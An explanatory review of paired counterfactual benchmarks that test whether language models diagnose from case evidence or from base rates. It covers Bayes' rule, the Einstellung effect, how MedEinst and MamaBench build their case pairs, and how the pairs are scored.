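# Paired counterfactual benchmarks of clinical diagnosis: do language models follow base rates or the evidence in the case?

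## Base rates, case evidence and the idea of a paired test

A paired counterfactual benchmark of clinical diagnosis tests language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, on pairs of written patient cases, or vignettes. The first case in each pair, the base case, usually describes a typical patient with some disease. The second, the altered case, changes a few findings so that a different disease becomes the correct answer. Some models name the first disease both times. Chen, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *MedEinst*, a benchmark of this kind, attribute such errors to "statistical shortcuts rather than patient-specific evidence", meaning that the model follows what is usual and overlooks the findings in the case. Whether they are right depends partly on how a good diagnostician should use knowledge of what is usual, since ignoring it would also be a mistake.

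### How a diagnosis combines the two

The base rate of a disease is how common it is in the relevant population before anyone considers the findings of the case. The findings are everything particular to the patient: symptoms, examination, test results. Bayes' rule, a theorem of probability, fixes how the two combine. It is simplest with two competing diseases, A and B, and in the form of odds:

posterior odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio

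P(A | E) / P(B | E) = (P(A) / P(B)) × (P(E | A) / P(E | B))

The prior odds are the base rate of A divided by the base rate of B. The likelihood ratio is the share of patients with A who show the finding E, divided by the share of patients with B who show it. The posterior odds are the probability of A divided by the probability of B once the finding is known. A finding equally common in both diseases has a likelihood ratio of 1 and does not change the odds, while a discriminating finding has a ratio well above or below 1.

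Suppose (the numbers are invented) that among a clinic's patients with sharp chest pain, 20 have a strained chest muscle for every one with a pulmonary embolism, a blood clot in an artery of the lung. The prior odds of embolism against strain are 1 to 20. One patient has a fast pulse. If half of embolism patients and a tenth of strain patients have a fast pulse, the likelihood ratio is 5, and the posterior odds are 5 to 20, or 1 to 4. The fast pulse makes embolism more likely than before, but strain is still four times as probable. A sensible doctor would rule out a clot before sending this patient home, but a test that accepts only the most probable diagnosis would have to count "strain" as correct.

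Another patient has a normal pulse and one swollen, tender calf. If 30% of embolism patients and 0.5% of strain patients have this combination, the likelihood ratio is 60. The posterior odds are then 60 to 20, so embolism is three times as probable as strain. In this clinic, the two diagnoses are equally probable at a likelihood ratio of 20, and embolism is more probable only when the ratio is higher.

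A low base rate can outweigh a positive test result in real figures as well as invented ones. *Visualizing the Bayesian 2-test case* gives a version of a well-known breast cancer screening problem in which 1% of the women have cancer, 80% of women with cancer have a positive mammogram, and so do 9.6% of women without it. The likelihood ratio of a positive result is a little over 8 and the prior odds are 1 to 99, so a woman with a positive mammogram has about a 7.8% chance of cancer.

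Base rates also differ between populations, so the same test result can mean different things in different patients. *Doctor, what does my positive test mean?* describes a prenatal screening test for chromosomal abnormalities. The prevalence of these abnormalities ranges from 1 in 1,000 for mothers aged 20 to 1 in 38 for mothers aged 42. The probability that a positive result is correct rises from 2% in young mothers to 34% in a relatively high-risk group.

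With many candidate diseases, one still works out the posterior probability of each and ranks them. Richens, Lee and Johri (2019) argue in *Counterfactual diagnosis* that the disease at the top of this list is not necessarily the diagnosis. Their example is an elderly smoker with chest pain, nausea and fatigue. Emphysema is common among such patients and correlates with the symptoms, but it is unlikely to be causing them, and a good doctor would suggest something like angina. They propose ranking each disease by how many of the symptoms would disappear if it were cured. "Counterfactual" in their title therefore refers to causes within a single patient, whereas in a paired benchmark it means only that the second case is an edited version of the first.

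### Too much weight and too little

A diagnostician can give the base rate too much weight, for example by sticking with muscle strain in the patient with the swollen calf, or too little, for example by diagnosing embolism from the fast pulse alone.

Medical writers call the first error "frequency bias", which Schmidgall, Harris and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluation and mitigation of cognitive biases in medical language models*, define as favouring a more frequent diagnosis when the evidence is unclear or ambiguous. This definition includes much correct behaviour. If the evidence is ambiguous, the likelihood ratio is near 1, the posterior odds are close to the prior odds, and the more frequent disease is the better answer. Favouring that disease becomes an error when the findings are strong enough to overturn the prior. In their experiment, they added a sentence to licensing-exam questions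 stating that doctors most often diagnose the case as a particular wrong disease, and accuracy fell by an average of 18.2% across six models. This does not isolate the error, because a model that changes its answer after reading the sentence may simply be trusting a false hint.

The classic evidence on human judgment concerns the second error. In *On the Psychology of Prediction*, Kahneman and Tversky (1973) told 85 people that psychologists had written short descriptions of 30 engineers and 70 lawyers, and told another 86 that there were 70 engineers and 30 lawyers. Everyone read the same five descriptions and judged how probable it was that each man was an engineer. Since the descriptions were identical, the likelihood ratios cancel, and the odds in the second group should have been (7/3)², or about 5.4, times those in the first. If the first group gave a man a 50% chance of being an engineer,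 the second should have given him about 84%. The mean judgments were 50% and 55%. When participants had no description, they used the base rates correctly, answering 30% and 70%. One description gave no information about the man's profession, yet people still ignored the base rate, and the median answer in both groups was 50%.

Doctors have much the same trouble with test results. Casscells and colleagues reported this in 1978, and *Illusion of knowledge in statistics among clinicians* lists their paper among eight that confirmed that clinicians struggle to work out the probability of disease after a test. In related work by Hoffrage and Gigerenzer, clinicians who received the figures as conditional probabilities got the answer right only about 10% of the time. A common mistake was to confuse the probability of disease after a positive result with the test's sensitivity. In the mammogram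 problem, that means answering 80% when the correct answer is 7.8%.

Part of this depends on how the problem is presented. *Boosting for insight and/or boosting for agency?* reports Gigerenzer and Hoffrage's 1995 finding that people reason better with counts than with percentages. For example, of 1,000 women, 10 have breast cancer and 9 of those test positive. About 89 of the 990 without it also test positive, so 9 of the 98 positive results are correct. Even so, the research on people gives no reason to expect that diagnosticians typically rely too much on base rates. That is the fault alleged in language models, and it is the opposite of the one psychologists alleged in people. The tasks also differ, since Kahneman and Tversky gave participants the base rate as a number, while a vignette usually omits it and a model has only what it learned in training about how common each condition is.

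### The water jars

Chen and colleagues call the models' error the Einstellung effect, a term from research on puzzles. *Einstellung* is German for a setting or an attitude, and the psychologist Abraham Luchins used it in 1942 for people's tendency to persist with a familiar solution after the problem has changed. His participants had to measure out a given amount of water using three jars, A, B and C. If the jars hold 21, 127 and 3 units, they can get 100 units by filling B, then pouring from it to fill A once and C twice (B − A − 2C).

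Crooks and McNeil (2009), in *Increased Practice with "Set" Problems Hinders Performance on the Water Jar Task*, describe the three types of problem in the series. The "set" problems come first, and only the long method solves them. The "critical" problems can be solved by either the long method or a much shorter one. Only the short method solves the "extinction" problem, where the goal is to get 25 units from jars A, B and C, which hold 28, 76 and 3 units. The long method gives 42, while A − C gives 25. Luchins found that children and adults who had practised the long method often kept using it on later problems, sometimes even where it gave a wrong result. People without the practice used the short method.

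People may keep using a clumsy method that still works or one that has stopped working, and only the second failing resembles a wrong diagnosis. The second is also rarer. When Crooks and McNeil ran the task with 81 undergraduates, only 24 used the short method on both of the first two critical problems, but 67 solved the extinction problem, where the practised method no longer works. Success on the extinction problem fell sharply with practice, from 95% of students given no set problems to 43% of those given forty. Thinking aloud does not seem to help, as Blech, Gaschler and Bilalić (2020) found no difference in the extent of the effect in *Why do people fail to see simple solutions?*

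The analogy with language models is loose in one important way. Crooks and McNeil controlled how much practice each student had, so they could show that more practice made students less flexible. For a model, the equivalent of practice is training data, which the builders of a diagnostic benchmark did not choose or vary. They can observe the persistence but have to infer its cause.

### What a second case adds

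Suppose a test consists of 100 unrelated chest-pain cases, 90 of muscle strain and 10 of embolism. A model that always answers "strain" scores 90%. So does a model that uses the findings in each case but misdiagnoses 10% of the cases of each disease. A paired test would instead use 100 strain cases and a copy of each, edited so that embolism becomes the correct answer.

| Model | Correct on 100 separate cases | Correct on 100 base cases | Correct on 100 altered cases | Pairs with both correct |
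|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always answers "strain" | 90 | 100 | 0 | 0 |
| Weighs the findings, errs one time in ten | 90 | 90 | 90 | about 81 |

(The 81 assumes that the second model's errors on the two halves of a pair are unrelated.)

Replacing the 90-to-10 mix with 50 separate cases of each disease would have exposed the first model just as well, because that model is so crude, but it could miss a model that uses a different shortcut. Suppose every strain patient in the balanced test has just been lifting weights and every embolism patient has just come off a long flight. A model that looks only for the gym or the flight gets all 100 cases right. It gets no pair right, because the altered case still mentions the gym and changes only the calf findings. The surrounding story is the same in both cases of a pair, so a model that relies on it can't get both right. Adewuyi, Sotome and colleagues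 (2026) object to separate scoring on similar grounds in *MamaBench*, a paired benchmark for maternal and child health: a model can answer correctly because a case happens to match its prior.

The edit must add findings that outweigh both the base rate and any evidence for the original diagnosis that remains in the unchanged text. In the worked example, if the altered case gained only a fast pulse, strain would still be the more probable diagnosis, and a model that repeated it would be right.

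### Where the method comes from

Researchers in language processing worked out most of this around 2020, using film reviews and reading-comprehension questions, with models far weaker than today's. They had noticed that models scored well on standard test sets by relying on accidental patterns in how people had written the questions.

Kaushik, Hovy and Lipton (2019), in *Learning the Difference that Makes a Difference with Counterfactually-Augmented Data*, paid crowd workers to rewrite negative film reviews as positive ones and positive reviews as negative ones. The workers had to keep each review coherent and make no unnecessary changes. A small neural network trained on the original reviews classified 79.3% of the originals correctly but only 55.7% of the rewrites, not much better than chance. When trained only on the rewrites, it classified 89.1% of the rewrites and 62.5% of the originals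 correctly. Rewriting reverses the label but keeps incidental features such as the film's genre, so a shortcut based on those features that works on one set fails on the other. Training on both sets raised the network's accuracy to 81.7% on the originals and 92.0% on the rewrites. The study also shows that a review can be minimally edited in different ways, since the changes two workers made to the same review overlapped by only about a quarter.

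The closest precursor of the diagnostic pair is the contrast set. In *Evaluating Models' Local Decision Boundaries via Contrast Sets*, Gardner, Basmova and colleagues (2020) had specialists make small changes by hand to questions from ten existing test sets, usually changing the correct answer. The specialists did not consult a model's answers while editing, so that the new questions would not simply target one model's weaknesses. The main measure was contrast consistency, the share of contrast sets in which a model answers every question correctly, including the original. On DROP, a reading test that involves arithmetic, a leading model scored 79.9 on the original questions, 54.2 on the edited ones and 39.0 on consistency.

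One of their ten tests closely resembles the question about base rates. In "We ate spaghetti with forks" the last two words attach to the verb, and in "We ate spaghetti with meatballs" they attach to the noun. Gardner and colleagues changed such phrases to flip the correct attachment, and a good parser (a program that works out sentence structure) got both versions right only 17.3% of the time. They attributed this to the parser having a default attachment based on the words before the phrase, which the phrase itself almost never changed.

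To check whether the edited questions were just harder or badly made, members of the team answered questions that others on the team had edited, from four of the test sets. Their scores dropped by between 0.4 and 6.8 points, much less than the models' did on the same sets. People who wrote the paper are not neutral subjects, but a diagnostic benchmark needs a check like this, because a drop in a model's score means little if competent humans' scores drop as far. Gardner and colleagues also pointed out that a contrast set can show that a model has the boundary between two answers in the wrong place near an example, but can't show that the boundary is right, because nobody can write out every nearby case.

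### Edits that should change the answer and edits that should not

*Beyond Accuracy* (Ribeiro, Wu and colleagues, 2020) introduced a testing method called CheckList, which distinguishes two kinds of edit. In an invariance test, the edit should not change the answer. For example, a complaint about an airline is equally negative whether the flight went to Cuba or Canada. In a directional expectation test, the edit should move the answer in a known direction, or at least not in the opposite one. For example, adding "You are lame" to the complaint should not make its sentiment score more positive. Google's commercial sentiment service failed 20.8% of the tests that switched locations and 34.6% of those that added a negative phrase.

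Whether an edit should change the answer depends on the question. Ribeiro and colleagues also tested models that judge whether two questions mean the same thing. Replacing a person's name in both questions should not change the verdict, but replacing it in only one should make the questions different. BERT, a widely used language model at the time, wrongly changed its verdict in 11.8% of the first tests and missed the difference in 35.1% of the second.

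Whether a change to the patient's details should change the diagnosis depends on the case. Changing "he" to "she" in the vignette of the strained chest muscle should not change the diagnosis. In a vignette about lower abdominal pain, the same edit makes ectopic pregnancy possible, so the right answer may well change. An edit can even change the right answer without altering a symptom or test result, by placing the patient in a population with different base rates. Changing the mother's age in prenatal screening can have this effect.

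A paired test needs both edits that should change the diagnosis and edits that should not. A model that always names the usual disease will pass every test in which the correct answer stays the same. If a model instead switches diagnosis whenever the wording changes, it will never repeat the old diagnosis in an altered case, and on that measure it will appear to follow the evidence. To detect this, a tester also has to make edits that should not affect the diagnosis and check whether the model's answer stays the same.

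## How the pairs are built

MedEinst (Chen et al., ACL, July 2026) automated almost every step of building its pairs. For MamaBench, clinicians wrote each case by hand. A third group let language models alter exam questions freely, and about three quarters of the attempts failed.

### The invented patients behind MedEinst

MedEinst's base cases come from DDXPlus, a public collection of about 1.3 million synthetic patients. Fansi Tchango, Goel and colleagues (2022) made it to train systems that question a patient and then produce a differential diagnosis, a ranked list of the diseases the patient might have. They started from a private knowledge base owned by Dialogue Health Technologies, a telemedicine company. Its compilers reviewed more than 20,000 medical papers to record how common each disease is by age, sex and region, and how strongly each symptom or risk factor points to it. The knowledge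 base covers 440 diseases, and DDXPlus uses the 49 related to cough, sore throat or breathing trouble.

A program generates the patients one at a time. It picks an age and a sex from census figures for New York State and usually places the patient in North America, though a quarter of patients have recently travelled. Next it picks a disease, using the disease's rate among people of that age, sex and region. Finally it goes through the symptoms and antecedents (items of medical history and risk factors) and decides on each according to its frequency in that disease. In symbols, where e₁, e₂ and so on are the patient's findings:

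P(patient) = P(age) × P(sex) × P(region) × P(disease | age, sex, region) × P(e₁ | disease, age, sex) × P(e₂ | disease, age, sex) × …

The average patient ends up with about ten symptoms and three or four antecedents.

Fansi Tchango and colleagues changed the real disease rates before using them in this formula. They lowered every rate above 100% a year to 100%, because otherwise three conditions (colds and similar infections, viral sore throat, and anaemia) would have accounted for more than half of the patients. They also raised every rate below 10% to 10%, so that rare diseases would appear. As a result, Ebola and Chagas disease, which are among the 49 diseases, are far more common in DDXPlus than in a New York clinic.

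The formula also treats findings as independent for a given disease, except where the knowledge base records a link between them. In real patients, findings often occur in clusters because one process in the body causes several of them. A program that draws findings separately can produce a patient with only part of a cluster, or a combination doctors would seldom see.

The ranked list of diagnoses comes from a different program, the company's own rule-based diagnostic system, which it had already used with real patients. Fansi Tchango and colleagues entered all of a patient's findings at once, answered "no" to any further question, and rescaled the scores to add up to 1. They excluded patients for whom the system was still asking questions after 30, and patients whose list did not contain the disease they had started from. They also deleted any disease outside the 49. On average, this removed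 between one and two diseases per patient, which together held about a tenth of the probability.

Every DDXPlus patient has a true disease, the one the program picked, and a separate ranking of possible diseases that may not put that disease first. The true disease ranks first for a little over 70% of patients. Fansi Tchango and colleagues describe an exception, a 79-year-old woman with knife-like chest pain. Her true disease is a spontaneous pneumothorax, a lung that has collapsed because air leaked into the space around it. She smokes, and both she and some of her relatives have had a pneumothorax before. Unstable angina still ranks first, at 26.2%, and pneumothorax seventh, at 6.0%. A doctor who reviewed the case called the true diagnosis "rare, but possible" in someone like her.

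### Keeping the near ties

Chen and colleagues started with 226,814 DDXPlus patients and kept only those whose true disease and its strongest competitor differ by less than 0.5% in probability. A patient whose list began with pneumothorax at 21.3% and pulmonary embolism at 21.0% would qualify, but the 79-year-old woman would not, because about 20 percentage points separate pneumothorax from unstable angina. For each patient kept, the competitor becomes the correct diagnosis in the altered case.

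They justify the filter by saying that prior probabilities alone cannot decide between the two diseases in such a patient, although the scores they compare already take the patient's symptoms into account. The filter also has a practical advantage they do not mention. When the two diseases are almost equally likely, a small edit can change which one is the better answer. Suppose the odds of the first disease against the second are 1 to 1. An editor removes a finding that is three times as common in the first disease and adds one that is three times as common in the second. The odds become roughly 1 to 9, so the second disease is clearly the better answer. If the odds had started at 20 to 1, the same edit would have left the first disease ahead, at 20 to 9.

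Chen and colleagues describe the base case as "a typical presentation" of its disease, but they select patients about whom the original diagnostic system was almost undecided. The diagnosis marked correct for the base case may therefore be only slightly more likely than the alternatives.

### Three prompts and a vote

A language model first turns each selected patient's coded data into a narrative in the first person. Chen and colleagues then use three prompts to produce the altered case:

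1. **Find.** The model receives the narrative and the DDXPlus lists of typical symptoms for both diseases. It has to pick out the one phrase that matters most among those typical of the original disease and not of the competitor. It may use only the lists, and none of its own medical knowledge.
2. **Replace.** From the competitor's list, the model chooses the finding that best matches the first in seriousness and in its role in the story, and words it as a patient would.
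3. **Insert.** The model rewrites the single sentence that contains the old phrase so that it conveys the new finding. It must leave everything else as it was.

Restricting the model to the lists should prevent it from inventing medical facts. But the lists show only which findings belong to each disease. The public DDXPlus files omit how strongly each finding favours one disease over another, which determines whether the edit is strong enough. Chen and colleagues could have estimated this from the 1.3 million patients by counting how many with each disease have a given finding, then calculating a likelihood ratio for every swap. These ratios would apply at least within the invented population.

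GPT-5, DeepSeek-R1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro each judged whether the altered case gave enough evidence to make its intended diagnosis "plausible and likely". A pair entered the benchmark if at least two of the three models approved it. The models also scored the cases out of ten for medical plausibility and fluency, but these scores did not affect which pairs were included. The accepted cases had median scores of about 8.0 for plausibility and about 8.3 for fluency.

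Asking the judges whether the intended diagnosis is plausible and likely is a weaker check than a paired test needs. If a patient has a 40% chance of embolism and a 55% chance of pneumothorax, embolism is plausible and likely but still the wrong answer, because pneumothorax is more likely. The judges were also shown the intended answer, and agreeing with a diagnosis is easier than arriving at one. A stricter check would have hidden the answer and asked each judge to choose between the two diseases. All three judges are also among the models that Chen and colleagues later tested. Four physicians separately reviewed a sample of 1,500 pairs.

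The finished benchmark has 5,383 pairs (10,766 cases) and covers all 49 diseases. Chen and colleagues made another 10,689 pairs for training models on the task. They do not report how many candidates the filter removed or how many the judges rejected, so the failure rate of the automated edits is unknown.

The test pairs come from the DDXPlus test set and the training pairs from its training set. Fansi Tchango and colleagues divided the patients by sampling within each disease. Chen and colleagues call the division chronological, but the patients are invented and have no dates. The division keeps the same patient from appearing in both sets. The sets are still alike in kind, because one program generated all the patients and one set of prompts produced all the edits. A model trained on the 10,689 training pairs would therefore have practised the same kind of edit that the 5,383 test pairs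 contain.

### Case 100473

Chen and colleagues print one pair side by side. The patient is a 22-year-old man in North America who smokes. He has chest pain like "a knife stroke" on the right side of the chest and in both breasts. He rates the pain 6 out of 10. It came on fast and gets worse when he breathes in deeply. He is short of breath, with a rapid pulse and low blood oxygen. At least one member of his family has had a pneumothorax. He has not been abroad in the last four weeks.

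The base case contains the line "I have had a spontaneous pneumothorax", and its answer key is spontaneous pneumothorax. The altered case differs only in that line, which reads "I have had a deep vein thrombosis (DVT)". A DVT is a clot in a deep vein, usually in the leg, and part of it can break off and travel to the lungs. The answer key for the altered case is pulmonary embolism.

As the prompts require, the swap replaces one past illness with another of similar seriousness. Every current symptom stays the same, and all of them fit both diseases. The smoking and the affected relative still favour pneumothorax, so the new answer is right only if the old clot outweighs them. Chen and colleagues label the family history a "distractor injection", but the swap didn't add it, since it appears in both versions.

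The word "pneumothorax" also appears twice in the base case and once in the altered case, while "embolism" appears in neither. A program that only searched the text for the name of a disease would get the base case right and give the same answer for the altered one. The model that Chen and colleagues use as their example did the same. Its answers may reflect a strong expectation of pneumothorax in young men with sudden chest pain, or just the presence of the word in the text.

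The printed pair is a form with headings for symptoms and antecedents and entries such as "On a scale of 0-10, the speed of onset is 9", although Chen and colleagues say that the conversion to prose gives the cases the noisy, unstructured character of real medical records. One entry describes the pain as "heartbreaking", an odd word for a physical symptom. Chen and colleagues state that the models received the cases in this format. If so, the "narratives" are first-person only in that many lines begin with "I", and a score for their fluency means little. The format may also affect the difficulty of the test. A changed finding on its own line is harder to miss than one in the middle of a paragraph, but the form gives it no more prominence than the rating for how precisely the patient can locate his pain.

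### Pairs written by clinicians

Adewuyi and colleagues, who work mainly at the maternal-health organisation HelpMum Africa, built MamaBench without a patient database. A three-member team covering obstetrics, gynaecology and paediatrics wrote its 217 pairs. Of the 434 cases, 254 concern children, 178 concern pregnancy or gynaecology, and two are unclassified. The cases are narratives. One, about a ten-day-old who is refusing to eat, begins "My baby was delivered at 37 weeks by a traditional birth attendant". The clinicians chose this style because patients' descriptions of their problems are less tidy than exam questions.

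The clinicians who wrote the cases set the answer keys as they wrote and used no real patient records, according to the *Dataset Card for MamaBench* (2026). Every pair then went through a clinical review to check that the text supports the diagnosis, the edit changes the diagnosis, and the edit is small. Adewuyi and colleagues do not report how many pairs the reviewers sent back or whether the reviewers were independent of the writers.

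The keys contain 371 different diagnoses, compared with 49 in MedEinst, though a few are probably duplicates. *MamaReason* (Adewuyi, Adepoju and colleagues, 2026), a later study of how one model answers these cases, reproduces keys that include both "Innocent murmur" and "Physiologic murmur", two names for the same harmless heart sound. "Normal pregnancy" is also a key, so a model sometimes has to recognise that nothing is wrong, whereas MedEinst has no healthy patients.

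The clinicians made each altered case by changing as few details as they could, in one of five ways. Adewuyi and colleagues name the five ways but give no examples, so the examples here are invented.

| Kind of edit | Base case | Altered case |
|---|---|---|
| Symptom substitution | Painless bleeding late in pregnancy: placenta praevia (a placenta lying over the cervix) | Bleeding with constant pain and a rigid womb: placental abruption (a placenta that has come away early) |
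| Severity escalation | High blood pressure and protein in the urine late in pregnancy: pre-eclampsia | The same, and the woman has had a seizure: eclampsia |
| Risk factor modification | A child with a lasting cough whose parents have asthma: asthma | The same cough, but a parent has untreated tuberculosis: tuberculosis |
| Temporal shift | A newborn who turns yellow on the third day: ordinary newborn jaundice | A newborn who turns yellow within hours of birth: jaundice from the breakdown of red blood cells |
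| Comorbidity introduction | New high blood pressure and protein in the urine late in pregnancy: pre-eclampsia | The same, in a woman with high blood pressure for years: pre-eclampsia on top of chronic hypertension |

After a symptom substitution, the new diagnosis is a rival that excludes the old one, but after a severity escalation it may be a worse stage of the same disease. In that case, a model that repeats "pre-eclampsia" has missed something important but still named the right disease. MedEinst's method produces rivals, because its two diagnoses are always separate entries in a list of 49. Comparing how often models fail on each kind of edit would be useful, but the public dataset of 217 pairs doesn't record the kind. It holds only two identifiers, the narrative and the key, so someone would have to classify the pairs first.

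### What counts as a minimal edit

Both benchmarks are described as using minimal edits. However, Adewuyi and colleagues note in *MamaReason* that MamaBench pairs "can change several observations", and one of the pairs they summarise does so.

Pair 183 concerns a full-term baby who is late in passing meconium, a newborn's first stool. In the base case, the baby is three days old and has passed no stool since birth. The abdomen is swollen and tense, and the baby is feeding poorly. The keyed diagnosis is Hirschsprung's disease, in which part of the bowel lacks the nerve cells that move its contents along. In the altered case, the baby is two days old and has passed stool after some mild interventions. The abdomen is soft and only slightly swollen, and the baby is feeding well. The keyed diagnosis is meconium plug syndrome, a temporary blockage. The two versions differ in the baby's age, stool,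 abdomen and feeding, whereas the two versions of Case 100473 differ in a single line.

A "minimal" edit could be one that changes few words, few findings, or little of the evidence. MedEinst's edits change few words, but they could still change the evidence a lot or a little. For example, replacing a vague ache with a scan that shows a clot would change one line and settle the diagnosis. If a slightly fast pulse replaced the ache instead, the edit would be just as short, but the original diagnosis might still be more likely.

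Adewuyi and colleagues define a minimal edit as the fewest changes to the findings that shift the diagnosis. One could test Pair 183 against this definition by undoing the changes one at a time. For example, if clinicians would still choose meconium plug syndrome when the second baby was feeding poorly and everything else stayed the same, the change in feeding was unnecessary. The partly edited versions would also be useful test cases, because they would show at what point a model changes its answer and whether clinicians change theirs at the same point.

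There is still a good medical reason to change findings together. A blocked bowel makes a baby's abdomen tense and also puts the baby off feeding. If the clinicians had made the abdomen soft in the edited case but kept the poor feeding, the case would have been more puzzling and perhaps less realistic. Every one-line edit carries this risk, so MedEinst may add odd combinations of findings to any that DDXPlus already contains.

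Changing several findings also has drawbacks. When a model gets the altered version of Pair 183 wrong, the answer doesn't show which finding it failed to use. The two cases share less text, which gives a model more opportunity to use shortcuts. But several findings now support the new diagnosis, so a model that repeats the old one has missed more evidence. The tense abdomen and the poor feeding have a common cause, though, so multiplying their likelihood ratios would exaggerate their combined weight.

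Two careful editors who agree on what a minimal edit is might still edit the same case differently, as Kaushik and colleagues' crowd workers did with film reviews. The edits in MedEinst and MamaBench therefore differ in size, and one benchmark may have a lower trap rate only because its edits are easier to notice.

### Letting models write their own altered cases

Chen and colleagues give a model narrow instructions, a chosen competitor and lists of symptoms. Deb Purkayastha, Bolla and Nandi (2026) give models much more freedom in *Beyond Accuracy: Counterfactual Fragility and Demographic Bias in Clinical Evaluation of LLMs*. They test whether a model that answers a medical question correctly can also identify what would have to be different for another answer to be right.

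The study tested six models on 150 questions from MedQA, a collection of multiple-choice questions in the style of the US medical licensing exam. Each model first answered a question. The target was the first option on the list that the model had not chosen. The model then had to rewrite the question with the smallest realistic change to the case that would make the target correct, and answer the new version. An attempt counted as valid if the model's new answer was the target and the change was plausible and limited in scope.

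Of the 900 attempts, 228 (25.3%) were valid. MedGemma 27B, a medical model from Google, produced 95 of these and succeeded 63.3% of the time. The other five models succeeded between 10.0% and 25.3% of the time. A version of DeepSeek-R1 had the lowest success rate at altering the questions, even though it answered 81.6% of the originals correctly.

One valid attempt concerned the starting dose of heparin, a drug that prevents clotting, for a man weighing 50 kg. The question gives a volume of 60 mL per kilogram and a target concentration of 0.5 units per mL, so the dose is 60 × 50 × 0.5 = 1,500 units. MedGemma changed his weight to 100 kg, which doubles the dose to 3,000 units, the target answer. This edit changes a calculation and has nothing to do with diagnosis.

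The most common failure, in 385 of the 672 invalid attempts, was a change to the case that did not change the answer. For example, in a question about a 24-year-old man with an inflamed bowel, GPT-4o mini changed the patient's sex to female, and the automated judge gave this full marks for plausibility. Another 175 attempts changed too much of the case, 104 restated the target answer without changing the clinical facts to support it, and 8 were unreadable.

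No one with medical training checked any of this. GPT-4o mini judged the plausibility of 837 of the 900 changes and MedGemma judged the other 63, though both models were also being tested. A deeper problem is that the model that writes each new case also supplies its answer, whereas a benchmark needs an answer key that does not depend on the model under test. An attempt therefore counts as a failure if the model writes a sound edit but then answers it wrongly, and it can count as a success if the model makes a trivial change and then wrongly switches to the target.

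The choice of target also makes the task harder than it would be for a benchmark builder. The first unchosen option may be so different from the original answer that no small change to the case would lead to it. Where the original answer was wrong, the target may already have been the correct answer. This could have happened fairly often, because the six models' accuracy on the original questions ranged from 55.0% to 87.1%. The figure of 25.3% is therefore a poor guide to how often a model could write a sound pair if given a close competitor and a list of symptoms.

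In the second half of the study, Deb Purkayastha and colleagues made edits that should usually not change the answer. They placed a phrase such as "A 45-year-old Black male presents with" before each question, using six combinations of race and sex, and 1,097 of 5,400 answers (20.3%) changed. Some of the edited questions made no sense, such as one that began "A 45-year-old white male presents with a 25-year-old woman", and a changed answer to such a question does not necessarily show bias. The idea is still worth copying with better edits, because neither MedEinst nor MamaBench includes edits that should leave the diagnosis unchanged.

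Models can also edit cases for reasons other than testing. *Improving Clinical Diagnosis with Counterfactual Multi-Agent Reasoning* (You, Chen and colleagues, 2026) has models alter a finding while they work on a diagnosis and measures how far their confidence shifts. These edits need no answer key, so they avoid the problem of keys that depend on the writer.

### Cost, scale and artefacts

| | MedEinst | MamaBench | Self-written cases |
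|---|---|---|---|
| Output | 5,383 test pairs and 10,689 training pairs | 217 pairs | 228 valid altered cases |
| Work involved | Seven model calls for each candidate pair | Two narratives by clinicians for each pair, then clinical review | About four attempts for each valid case |
| Control over the edit | One sentence, with the new finding taken from a fixed list | Clinicians' judgment, sometimes with several findings changed | Left to the model |
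| Source of the new key | The competing disease, confirmed by two of three models | The clinicians who wrote the case | The exam option set as the target |

MedEinst uses seven calls per pair, one to write the narrative, three to edit it and three to judge it. The 16,072 accepted pairs therefore took at least 112,000 calls, which cost little compared with clinicians' time. Adewuyi and colleagues acknowledge that writing cases by hand limits how fast MamaBench can grow, and they deliberately kept it small so that experts could attend to every case.

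MedEinst has about 220 cases for each disease, enough to compare how often models go wrong on different diseases, such as embolism and pneumonia. MamaBench covers a broad range of diagnoses but has barely more than one case for each, so it can't support such comparisons. Its scores are also coarser because it has only 217 pairs, and a single pair changes the share of pairs with both cases correct by almost half a percentage point.

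The methods leave different patterns in the cases. An altered case in MedEinst describes an ordinary patient, with one line that conflicts with the rest. A model trained on such pairs could learn to find that line and answer with whatever disease it suggests, without weighing the other evidence. This would raise its score but would be dangerous with real patients, whose histories are full of stray details. MamaBench had only three writers, so their habits of phrasing or favourite clues could recur across all 434 cases. The self-written cases are unsuitable for comparing models, because each model faced a different set of altered questions and a model that wrote easy ones had an advantage.

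All public test cases become less useful as they enter the text on which companies train new models, a risk that the *Dataset Card for MamaBench* mentions. The automated method has a clear advantage here, because Chen and colleagues can use some computing to generate pairs for new patients whenever the old ones have leaked, while the MamaBench clinicians would have to write another 434 cases.

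## Scoring pairs: baseline accuracy, robust accuracy and trap rate

A model diagnoses the two cases of a pair separately. In *MamaReason*, for example, Adewuyi and colleagues gave their model the 434 MamaBench narratives independently, so nothing it wrote about a base case could influence its answer to the altered one. In the water-jar experiments, by contrast, people had just practised the old method when they met the new problem. The scorer compares the model's two answers afterwards. If they match, the reason must be the text that the cases share or what the model learned in training.

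### The possible outcomes

If every answer is either right or wrong, a pair has four possible outcomes: both right, only base right, only altered right, and neither. "Only base right" covers two kinds of failure. The model may repeat the old diagnosis, or it may notice that something has changed and name some third disease. Case 100473, the young man whose past pneumothorax becomes a past deep vein thrombosis, illustrates them all:

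| Answer to the base case (key: pneumothorax) | Answer to the altered case (key: embolism) | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Pneumothorax | Embolism | Both right |
| Pneumothorax | Pneumothorax | Only base right (repeat) |
| Pneumothorax | Pneumonia | Only base right (third diagnosis) |
| Pneumonia | Embolism | Only altered right |
| Pneumonia | Pneumonia | Neither |

The main scores are fractions of these counts:

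- baseline accuracy = (both right + repeats + third diagnoses) / all pairs
- robust accuracy = both right / all pairs
- persistence trap rate = repeats / (both right + repeats + third diagnoses)
- any-error trap rate = (repeats + third diagnoses) / (both right + repeats + third diagnoses)

Robust accuracy is Gardner and colleagues' contrast consistency applied to sets of two cases. Both trap rates exclude every pair whose base case the model got wrong, because if a model can't recognise a pneumothorax at all, the fact that it also misses the embolism tells us little about fixation.

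Researchers studying how models handle altered documents made the same choice earlier. They replace a name or date in a passage and check whether the model gives the answer it learned in training or the one now in the passage. *Rich Knowledge Sources Bring Complex Knowledge Conflicts* (2022) restricts this test to questions that the model had first answered correctly. *Context versus Prior Knowledge in Language Models* (2024) explains that counting how often a model gives the original answer reveals little about its behaviour if the model may never have known that answer.

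### One name for two rates

Chen and colleagues call their main score the Bias Trap Rate. Their formula counts a failure only when the model repeats the base diagnosis, so the score is the persistence trap rate. The abstract, in both the preprint and the ACL version, describes the rate more loosely as the "probability of misdiagnosing traps despite correctly diagnosing controls". That description would also count a third diagnosis, one that is neither the base diagnosis nor the correct one.

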